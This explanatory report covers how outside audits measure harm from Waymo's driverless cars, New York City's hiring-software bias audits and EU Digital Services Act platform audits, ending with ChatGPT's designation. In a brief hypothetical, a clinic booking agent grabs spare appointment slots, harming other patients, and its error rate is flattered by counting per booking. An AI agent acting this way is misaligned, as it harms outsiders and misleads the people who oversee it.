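Delays to emergency services also rarely appear in the data that companies must report, according to a republished Verge article. It gives the example of a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Any harm from the delay would be in the patient's medical records. California has at least made such delays easier to limit. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and that officials can order a fleet to leave an area within two minutes.

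A long safety record can also hide a recent decline in safety. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, says that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so old miles may be a poor guide to the safety of today's cars. Waymo replies that splitting the miles by software version would leave too few for reliable statistics. Both are right, and the problem is greatest for the worst injuries because they are rare. Suppose a fleet drives five million miles a week and has about three crashes a year that cause serious injury, which is close to Waymo's rate. If an update doubled the risk, the fleet would have about six such crashes in the following year, and an auditor still couldn't rule out bad luck. Incidents such as passing a stopped school bus happen more often and could give an earlier warning. Federal investigators are already using them this way, according to The Straits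 Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. They are investigating whether a 2025 update failed to stop Waymos from passing school buses, since most of the violations came after it.

### Traffic, buses and jobs

Driverless cars with a lower crash rate per mile reduce injuries only if they don't add too many miles. Waymo argues that its service would have to raise total traffic by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. Its case is stronger than that figure suggests. If its cars crash 0.67 times per million miles and human drivers 3.77 times, total crashes fall as long as more than about 18% of Waymo's miles replace miles that people would have driven.

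Auditors can't tell whether a driverless car service makes the streets safer without finding out how its passengers would otherwise have travelled. It probably does when it replaces a tired person's drive home, but probably not when it replaces a bus trip. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) cites the transport researcher Todd Litman's finding that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers.

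Streetsblog USA also cites a report that Waymos spend nearly 15% more time driving around empty than Uber and Lyft cars do, which adds tens of thousands of miles of traffic a day. Those miles slow down other people, yet they also increase the total mileage by which Waymo divides its crashes. If 40% of miles were empty, for example, the cars would have 1.12 injury crashes for every million miles with a passenger on board. That is higher than their rate over all miles, but still 70% below the human rate per vehicle mile.

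The evidence on jobs consists mostly of warnings. The Independent's *Driverless Waymo taxis blocked from working in new cities after accidents* (2024) reports taxi unions' fear that the cars will put human drivers out of work. To measure the effect on drivers, an auditor could track their hours and earnings in cities before and after Waymo arrives, and compare them with those in cities Waymo has not yet entered. This would be weaker evidence than the French job experiment because Waymo chooses its cities, and probably prefers those where demand for taxis is growing.

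### What an outside audit covered

An outside auditor has examined Waymo's remote assistance programme, which lets a car request more information from a human in an unusual situation. Waymo says the audit showed that the programme follows industry best practice. This is useful evidence about one part of the system, but the standard comes from the industry, and even excellent assistants can't help a car that fails to detect that it needs them. For example, a car that misidentifies a closed lane as open might never send a request.

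Before it releases new software, Waymo relies on a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. An audit of the safety case for freeway driving would have been more relevant to the November ban. The auditor could have asked what evidence Waymo had that its cars would recognise a construction closure and, after the May incidents, that the fix worked.

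### What software agents lack

The crash comparison depends on several things that software agents mostly lack, as the clinic's booking agent shows.

| What the comparison needs | Driverless taxi | Booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| A recognisable harm | An injury crash | A longer wait, which the patient may not connect with an agent |
| Reports | Companies must report crashes to the federal regulator | The clinic may not know that it has anything to report |
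| A measure of use | Miles driven | Bookings, requests or hours, with no agreed unit |
| A human benchmark | Police records and traffic estimates | Perhaps a few notes about receptionists' mistakes |
| A way to identify the agent | Usually a name on the side of the car | Possibly nothing, if it uses the website as a patient would |

A company can make its error rate look better by choosing a favourable unit of use. Suppose the clinic agent starts holding a spare slot for every patient but makes no more unauthorised bookings than before. It now makes twice as many bookings, so its error rate per booking halves, even though the spare bookings cause more trouble for everyone else. Errors per patient served would be a better measure, and the auditor should choose it before seeing the results.

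Even a duty to report needs careful design. IIHS found that 1,692 reports covered only 977 separate incidents, partly because companies had filed updates and duplicates. Some descriptions were completely redacted. Teoh and colleagues read each description, but they think this will be unsustainable as fleets grow. They want the government to mark one main report per crash and require companies to report mileage by month and place. A register of agent incidents would need equivalent requirements from the start, since agents can produce incidents far faster than cars can.

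The human benchmark is the hardest to supply. An agent's logs could record every wrong booking, whereas a receptionist who books the wrong day may correct it without telling anyone. Comparing the two records would make the agent look worse than it is, just as comparing every scrape a Waymo reports with police records of human drivers' crashes would make Waymo look worse. The clinic could have someone check a random sample of human bookings with the same care, but only while people still make them. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the places and years that IIHS studied, over 4,000 times as many as Waymo, so there was plenty of human driving to compare the cars with. A clinic that hands all its bookings to agents at once will have no human bookings from the same period to compare with theirs.

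## New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain software that helps them decide whom to hire or promote. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require such audits of commercial algorithms. The employers use the software, but the audits examine its effects on applicants, who are outsiders. The audits need no human benchmark because they compare groups of applicants with one another.

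### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score or a ranking, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. It counts a tool as covered only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the output alone
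- gives the output more weight than any other factor
- uses the output to overrule other evidence, including a person's decision.

Suppose two banks license the same program. One gives the program's score 60% of the weight and an interview 40%. The other gives the score 30%, the interview 40% and references 30%. With these weights, the law would require only the first bank to audit the program, even though an applicant could get the same score at both.

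An employer with a covered tool must hire an auditor who has no financial stake in the company or the result. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates can ask for another form of assessment, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

### The impact ratio

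The central measure in these audits is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

Some tools give scores and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, which can hide a large difference among the top scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 5% ÷ 15%, or 0.33.

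American regulators have long judged such ratios by the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact means that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage, intentionally or not. A ratio of 0.6 would invite investigation but wouldn't prove illegal discrimination, which could still exist at a ratio of 0.85.

Small samples are a further reason for caution. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, also require the difference to pass a standard statistical test:

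z = difference in selection rates ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the selection rate for both groups together, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each. The difference counts as significant if z, ignoring its sign, is at least 1.96. If 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men are selected, z is about 2.9. If 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men are selected, the impact ratio is still 0.6, but z is only 0.9, so the difference could easily be chance.

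Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.1 and still comply, although other discrimination laws would apply.

### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Eleven employers had published both. Most of the employers in the sample were firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

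The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, or may have emailed the notice to applicants. Others may not have heard of the law, may have been waiting for an auditor, or may have paid for an audit and kept it private. Only some of these explanations involve a breach, and nobody can tell which one applies by looking at an employer's website. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

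An employer with a bad result also has a reason to hide it, because a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost far more. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the reports they found were below 0.8. Yet *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports that, according to auditors, many, if not most, tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Employers hiding their worst results seems the best explanation for why so few published ratios were low, though this evidence doesn't prove it.

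### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered a larger collection of 116 audits published by November 2024 and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This looks worse than the earlier result, partly because it counts audits instead of ratios. The earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each, and if 9 in every 386 ratios fall below 0.8 at random, about half of reports that size will include at least one. But many of the 116 audits may have had fewer ratios, so the counting method probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

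Auditors also used different methods. The law requires them to divide each group's rate by that of the most selected group, so no ratio should exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits had one that did. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. They may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. When an employer has too little data, the auditor may pool data from other employers or use test data. One audit used scores from a random number generator, so it did not measure how the tool treats real applicants.

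Missing information is a bigger problem, because many applicants don't state their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants haven't stated their sex. If those 50 were all women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If they were all women and the tool selected them, the ratio would be 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That figure rests on an extreme assumption, and it fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants were divided among groups in the same proportions as the known ones.

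The auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed described serious difficulty getting the data they felt they needed. The employer hires the auditor, but a software vendor usually holds the model and its training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the city's rules leave the auditor or a standards body to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, so two auditors can follow the same law and produce results that can't be compared.

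### How pooling jobs can hide bias

A hiring tool can favour one group for some jobs and another group for others. This invented example shows how those differences can cancel out when an auditor combines the results for all the jobs.

| Job | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.5 |
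| Both together | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.0 |

Bommasani and colleagues found a similar problem in real data from pymetrics, a company whose software assesses applicants by how they play online games. The data covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when the researchers examined each position separately, about 11% showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Those positions received 26% of all applications from people who said they were Black.

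In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explains that the results differed because earlier research had averaged across all the positions that a vendor screened for. The city's example calculation of the ratios appears to combine data in the same way, even across employers. Combining data this way is a poor fit for applicants, who apply for particular jobs, and for federal guidelines, which assess discrimination job by job.

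The same data revealed an effect that no single employer's impact ratio could show. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software rejected 4% every time, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Some employers used the same model, so applying to another of them did not get the applicant a new evaluation. This can happen to people of any race or sex, and each employer's audit could still find no problem. To detect it, an auditor has to track applicants across employers, and the vendor may be the only party with the records. In this case, pymetrics supplied them voluntarily and could not veto the research.

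### Enforcement

The department relied on complaints, which was a poor way to find employers that hid their use of AI. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published in 2024, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action a year later.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. His team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it reviewed compliance. The audit also made 13 recommendations. These figures are better evidence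 of weak enforcement than of widespread lawbreaking, because the 17 cases were only potential breaches.

The department has since gained staff and money. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive approach under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. In September 2026, Levine announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. In October, the department proposed a rule that would stop companies from escaping liability under consumer-protection law by blaming their technology. Its largest settlement that autumn, $131.5 million from DoorDash, was over delivery workers' pay. It shows what the department can do, but not whether it will pursue unaudited hiring software.

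Mondaq's *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous To Employers* explains that an executive order in April 2025 pulled back federal enforcement against practices that disadvantage a group when there is no proof of intent to discriminate. Private lawsuits continue, so employers still have a reason to avoid disclosing a low impact ratio. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in employment decisions, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). New York City's audit law, by contrast, requires employers only to measure the effect and publish it.

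### The case for a narrow measure

An auditor can calculate the impact ratio from four numbers without seeing inside the model, and a reader can check the division. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the reported selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants in the same table. Readers could not catch that kind of error in a report that only called a tool "responsible". The ratio also works for any hiring method, including one that uses no software.

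Most of the law's failures have little to do with the ratio. Employers decide whether the law covers them, they can keep bad results private, and pooling data across jobs can hide differences between them. The city could fix much of this without changing the ratio. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and the agency to publish all audits in one place. Bommasani and colleagues want a separate ratio for each position. These changes would make it much harder to hide a bad result, but missing data would remain a problem.

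Even a flawed law may change what employers do. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using hiring software for jobs in New York City. Whether that helped applicants is unclear, because the law doesn't require employers to measure bias among the people who replace the software.

The ratio does not measure whether a tool picks good workers. Software that chose half of all applicants by lottery would score close to 1 in a large sample, but it would be useless to the employer. The ratio also doesn't account for qualifications, so it can't settle the kind of dispute over error rates that COMPAS provoked. Bommasani and colleagues also had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they could not tell whether the people the software repeatedly rejected would have done the jobs well. To find out, an employer would need to track how well its hires performed, ideally including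 some whom the software would have rejected.

The ratio also does not measure effects on the labour market. If applicants who use AI agents displace equally qualified applicants who do not, every racial group could still have the same selection rate.

### From a score to a series of actions

A recruitment agent might search for candidates, invite some to apply, screen their applications, interview them and rank those who remain. If women get through each stage at 90% of the men's rate, every stage has an impact ratio of 0.9 and passes the four-fifths rule. But the ratio for the whole process is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. An auditor should therefore calculate one ratio from the first search to the final offer, and one for each stage to locate the problem.

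The auditor would also have to decide who counts as an applicant. Suppose the agent invites 900 men and 100 equally suitable women, then advances half of each group. The ratio of the two selection rates is 1, but the calculation leaves out the women the agent never contacted. The agent's log would need to include everyone it considered and, if possible, the auditor should compare that list with the people qualified for the job.

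Local Law 144 might not cover a hiring agent. The law defines the tools it covers by their simplified output and the weight the employer gives it, but an agent can also affect a candidate's chances by replying late or offering an inconvenient interview time. An employer could also argue that a manager made the final decision, even if the agent chose the only three candidates the manager met.

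## European audits of large platforms, now extended to ChatGPT

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is much broader than New York's law, which covers one kind of software and one kind of harm. The DSA requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to look for ways they might harm the public, reduce the danger, and pay an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. In August 2026 the European Commission, which supervises these services, added ChatGPT to the list of those covered.

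### The yearly cycle

Every service on the list has to go through the same steps.

1. The provider assesses the systemic risks that arise from the design, working or use of its service (Article 34). It must also do this before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks.
2. It takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them (Article 35).
3. An independent auditor checks whether the provider has complied with these duties and its others under the law (Article 37). The provider must give the auditor access to all relevant data.
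4. The provider publishes its risk assessment, the audit report and an account of what it has done about the auditor's recommendations (Article 42).
5. Researchers whom the authorities have vetted can request internal data to study systemic risks, and other researchers can collect what is already public on the service (Article 40).

The maximum fine is 6% of a company's global annual turnover, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The duty to assess new functions before launch can also have consequences. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* gives the example of TikTok Lite Rewards, a programme that TikTok withdrew from the EU.

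### Two meanings of systemic risk

The DSA doesn't define systemic risk in general terms. It lists the risks that providers must assess:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, freedom of expression, media pluralism and protection from discrimination
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, minors and people's physical or mental well-being.

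The EU's AI Act of 2024 also uses the term "systemic risk", applying it to general-purpose AI models. The Act defines it as a risk specific to these models' high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on a model.

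Neither law fits the clinic's booking agent well. Moving appointments from patients without agents to patients with them could plausibly count as an effect on society as a whole, but refreshing a booking page doesn't require one of the world's most advanced models. DSA audits cover whole services, so they could include a harmful setting such as double-booking. But the auditor would have to place the lost appointments under one of the listed headings, perhaps public health, and the duties would apply only if the agent had a very large number of users.

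### Why nearly every service fails

The first audits appeared in late 2024 and the second round a year later. The table gives the results as counted by KPMG, itself one of the auditors, in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
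| Single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

In 2025, only the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive overall opinion. Snapchat's was positive with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received none.

Most services fail overall because, under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the auditor reaches a conclusion on each obligation, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A service with 50 obligations and an independent 11% chance of failing each one would pass them all about 0.3% of the time. If the chance of failing each obligation fell to 6%, the service would still pass them all only about 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰). Nearly halving the failures would therefore hardly change the share of services that fail overall, which is roughly what happened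 between the two rounds.

Overall opinions are not consistent across platforms. KPMG found that X, formerly Twitter, received no negative conclusion on any single obligation in 2025, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many open investigations. For Facebook and Instagram, the same circumstance led to no overall opinion.

The conclusions on single obligations are more informative, but the improvement in them may be smaller than it looks. The three percentages for each year add up to 100, so they leave out obligations on which an auditor reached no conclusion. An auditor who declines to judge an obligation that a service is failing therefore lowers the failure rate. Results also depend on how finely the auditor divides the law. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in 2024 and the highest share of any service in 2025, but its auditor judged whole articles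 of the law, and KPMG applied each verdict to every obligation in the article.

The 2025 results also differ a lot between duties.

| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Tell people promptly what happened to their reports of illegal content, and how to appeal (Article 16(5)) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

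Platforms probably did better in audits on protecting elections and public health than on sending notices because compliance with the notice rules is easier to check. Auditors can tell whether a notice was late or left out the right of appeal, but there is no agreed standard for an adequate assessment of risks to public debate.

The third round of reports was coming out in late November 2026, and some were still missing on 1 December. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. Pornhub again refused to check the age of every visitor, arguing that such checks would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on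 protecting minors for the second year running.

Generative AI also features far more than in earlier rounds. Google added the risks that people thinking about suicide will turn to AI and that people will form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but Scott and Jahangir could not tell what share of the platform's AI-generated material this covered.

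### What the first auditors left out

The accountancy firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel read most of the reports and found serious gaps, using EY's audits of Facebook and YouTube as the main examples.

The most obvious gap was that auditors skipped duties the Commission was already investigating, so readers learned least about the areas where a regulator had reason to worry. EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including those on assessing and reducing systemic risks, and KPMG reached none on six provisions for TikTok.

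When auditors did reach a conclusion, they often used a criterion that came from the platform. In its Facebook audit, EY generally copied the text of the law and added Facebook's own definitions of any vague words. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY was not to give opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no instance in the audit of EY telling Meta that a definition was inadequate.

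Article 38 requires large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram didn't keep this setting after users chose it. EY didn't raise this as a problem. An auditor who had first asked what the law was meant to achieve would probably have concluded that the choice has to last to be worth much.

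Auditors also did little testing. To check whether Facebook confirms that it has received a report of illegal content, EY inspected "a submission" and found that Facebook had sent the confirmation automatically. It is unclear from the published account whether EY tried different devices, languages or kinds of content. Holznagel points out that under an earlier German law on social networks, testers had sent platforms many reports and watched how they responded.

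The auditors mostly checked whether a risk assessment had followed a procedure. For YouTube, EY inspected the scoring criteria, the thresholds and the reasons for each score. It is unclear from EY's report whether it questioned those criteria or made its own estimate of any risk. An auditor working this way could find nothing wrong with a well-documented assessment that scored a serious danger at only one out of five.

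The last gap concerns the platforms' algorithms. EY, KPMG and Deloitte all stated that they gave no opinion on how these were designed, operated or monitored. EY explained that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may contain their programmers' biases. Holznagel reasonably sees this as a reason to examine them more closely. The audit rules require auditors to test algorithms only when they have "reasonable doubts", but auditors may do more, and years of research and leaks from inside the companies had given them many reasons for doubt.

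In November 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's "For You" feed draws people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, including some about sadness, isolation and body image. According to the Czech television report *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK* (ČT24), the Commission found that the "not interested" button may fail to change the feed because the algorithm gives more weight to how long people watch. It also found that TikTok had not properly assessed this risk. TikTok can still contest the findings. Auditors could have looked for these problems, but two years earlier KPMG had given no opinion on the same duties and system.

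### The auditors' reasons

Albert traces the auditors' practice of skipping duties under investigation to guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The group argues that the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen, which could change the conclusion. Albert adds that auditors worry about being held liable if they approve something the Commission later finds illegal. They were also cautious about systemic risks because they had no settled benchmarks, so any firm judgement would have been partly subjective.

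Holznagel replies that the DSA contains no exception for duties under investigation. An auditor can remove sensitive information from the public version of a report. EY also confirmed that Meta had cooperated fully, so lack of access was no excuse.

Unseen evidence is a much stronger reason to withhold a pass than to withhold a finding of failure. The Commission's files could show that a platform that looked compliant was breaking the law. They are less likely to clear a platform that told its auditor it had assessed a risk but couldn't produce the assessment. An auditor could therefore report the failures it found and withhold only its approval.

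### X replaces its auditor

When FTI audited X in 2024, the Commission had been investigating the company since December 2023. FTI still judged the duties under investigation, and it was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on systemic risks. According to Albert, FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from data but never produced it.

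Under X's policy of "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", more borderline posts stay up but fewer people see them. FTI also criticised X for presenting this policy only as a way to reduce risk, and expected it to consider whether leaving the posts up created risk too. Most auditors avoided such questions about substance, but Albert still considers much of FTI's audit a check on procedure.

X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks. It argued that the law was uncertain and that the Commission was still investigating and might disagree with FTI. For the next audit it hired BDO, which followed the industry guidance and reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation. X went from being the only service with negative conclusions on systemic risks to having no negative conclusions at all, without making the changes FTI recommended.

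Nobody outside X can be sure why it changed auditors. The law allows it, and some EU rules on other kinds of audit require companies to change regularly so that auditors don't get too close to their clients. AliExpress also changed auditors, while Pornhub kept FTI after a bad result and got another. But the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, and X's example shows other companies that a critical auditor is easy to replace. The Commission could remove much of the benefit of switching by requiring a new auditor to follow up every failure that the previous one found.

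### Testing a platform with simulated users

Better auditors would still need better methods. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) compared the 2024 audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on three duties that depend on algorithms. One was the ban on showing advertisements based on profiling to users whom a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be under 18.

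For YouTube, EY reported that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" how the service tells minors from adults, but gave neither a method nor an error rate. For Facebook and Instagram, EY accepted a definition of reasonable certainty based on the age a user had typed in. A 12-year-old who claimed to be 30 would count as an adult under this definition, so the audit didn't need to test whether Meta could identify her as a minor.

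TikTok's audit shows how an auditor's candour can count against a company. KPMG said it could not tell whether changing the settings had properly altered people's recommendations throughout the period, because it lacked evidence on all the changes to the system. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok tended to get negative conclusions where its auditor acknowledged such limits, while other platforms got positive conclusions on claims with little published support. A reader who compared only the verdicts could easily have mistaken TikTok's more careful audit for evidence of a worse platform. However, four reports are a small sample, and the researchers couldn't see the confidential annexes, which may contain more detail.

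Solarova and colleagues trace the problem to methods that accountants developed for financial records and computer controls. An auditor inspects documents, interviews managers, and watches a procedure or repeats it, then assumes that a control that works now will keep working. A recommendation algorithm keeps learning from new data, so it may behave differently next week even if nobody has changed its settings.

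One proposed method is to simulate users, observe how the algorithm responds and analyse the responses for signs of a breach. To test whether a platform uses profiling to advertise to minors, an auditor could, for example, create 200 accounts with a stated age of 15. For a week, half would watch football and half would watch make-up tutorials. Then all of them would watch the same neutral videos while the auditor recorded the advertisements. If sports brands accounted for 20% of the advertisements shown to the football accounts and 5% of those shown to the others, the platform would probably be using the accounts' past behaviour. The neutral videos are needed because an advertisement that only matches the video beside it doesn't involve profiling.

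Tests of this kind can catch a platform giving false information about itself. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok accounts that had never left a comment. For 34% of the videos shown to these accounts, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who relied on TikTok's explanations would have recorded a false account of how it chose videos.

Simulated users have weaknesses too. The results can depend on details such as session length, and a platform may change the feature before anyone can repeat the test. A program that scrolls through videos also can't show how a lonely teenager feels after watching them for three hours, so an auditor would need studies of real people to learn that.

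The method should also work for agents. An auditor could estimate the clinic agent's effect on outsiders by simulating patients with and without agents. The simulation could run on a copy of the booking page so that no real patient would lose an appointment to the test.

### What the audits have achieved

Despite their faults, the audits have made public some rules that the platforms had not disclosed. According to the Facebook report, the company treats 72 hours as a timely response to a complaint. It defines a user who "frequently" posts manifestly illegal content as someone with seven infringements in a year, and then blocks that user for 24 hours. Holznagel thinks this is surprisingly lenient, a criticism nobody could have made before the number was published.

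The audits have also found failures, such as the missing notices about reports of illegal content. Platforms have fixed some of them, at least according to their auditors. In 2024, between 13% and 25% of conclusions on the various rules about recommendations were negative, and in 2025 none were. But KPMG reports that many platforms still give too little detail about how heavily their algorithms weigh different factors.

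It is harder to tell whether the risk assessments have improved. KPMG concludes that the companies' frameworks matured in 2025. In *From First to Second Iteration*, Liberties and EPD examined the same year's reports and found no substantive development in how the companies understand and address risks to public debate and elections. In *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), EDRi doubts that the current assessments can hold companies accountable. These judgements could all be right if the companies now document their work better but reach mostly the same conclusions.

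The Commission's enforcement is a partial check on the auditors. In March 2026 it issued preliminary findings against Stripchat, the only service with a fully positive audit, and opened proceedings against Snapchat, which had the next best result. A good audit result has evidently not been much of a guide to which services the Commission would pursue. However, neither action is a final decision, and the Commission may have looked at different periods or had different evidence.

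The Commission can also judge a risk assessment itself. In May 2026 it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to assess the systemic risks from illegal products, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Temu had not published an audit by December 2025. The fine shows that it is possible to decide whether assessments are good enough, which makes the auditors' reluctance to judge them harder to defend. But the fine came two years after Temu joined the list, and a yearly audit is supposed to find problems sooner.

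### How ChatGPT became a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category that until then contained only Google Search and Bing. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers questions partly by searching the web. The additional duties that come with the designation apply by January 2027.

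The designation rests on OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. Search Engine Journal reports that this figure covers only ChatGPT's search function, over the six months to March 2026. It therefore excludes people who use ChatGPT only for other purposes, such as drafting letters or talking through a bad day.

Lawyers had argued for months about whether a chatbot could be a search engine, which the DSA defines as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that ChatGPT qualifies because of its function, even though it writes an answer rather than returning a list of links. The European Commission has now accepted that ChatGPT qualifies, but it is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the DSA's duties cover. The Commission had not published the text of its decision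 by 6 November.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, consider how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, but that may not mean it covers all of them, since Snapchat's designation was for its social network and didn't extend to its private messages. However, Article 34 requires a provider to assess its service and "related systems", which could well include the chat function. Even on a narrow reading, they argue, OpenAI would have to examine how the model's training and design affect the information people receive through search.

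The broad reading seems to fit the purpose of the law better. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a worrying symptom may not notice whether it has searched the web, and bad advice is just as dangerous either way. An audit limited to answers that used search could cover some answers in a conversation and leave out others.

Designation also gives researchers a right to data. They can access public data without vetting, but this may yield less from ChatGPT than from a social network such as X, because conversations with ChatGPT are mostly private. Researchers will therefore rely heavily on the slower process for vetted access. In Germany, applicants had withdrawn six of the first eight requests for such access by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land.

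The duties of the first 19 services began in August 2023, and the public saw their audits about 15 months later. At the same pace, ChatGPT's first audit would appear in the spring of 2028. By then OpenAI will probably have replaced the model several times.

### Whether an agent would be covered

The Commission's announcement leaves unclear whether the DSA covers ChatGPT when it acts as an agent. Looking through clinics' websites for an available appointment is plainly a search, but booking the appointment is harder to classify. OpenAI could argue that filling in a form is a separate service. The Commission could answer that booking relies on the same model, account and memory as the search, so it is at least a related system.

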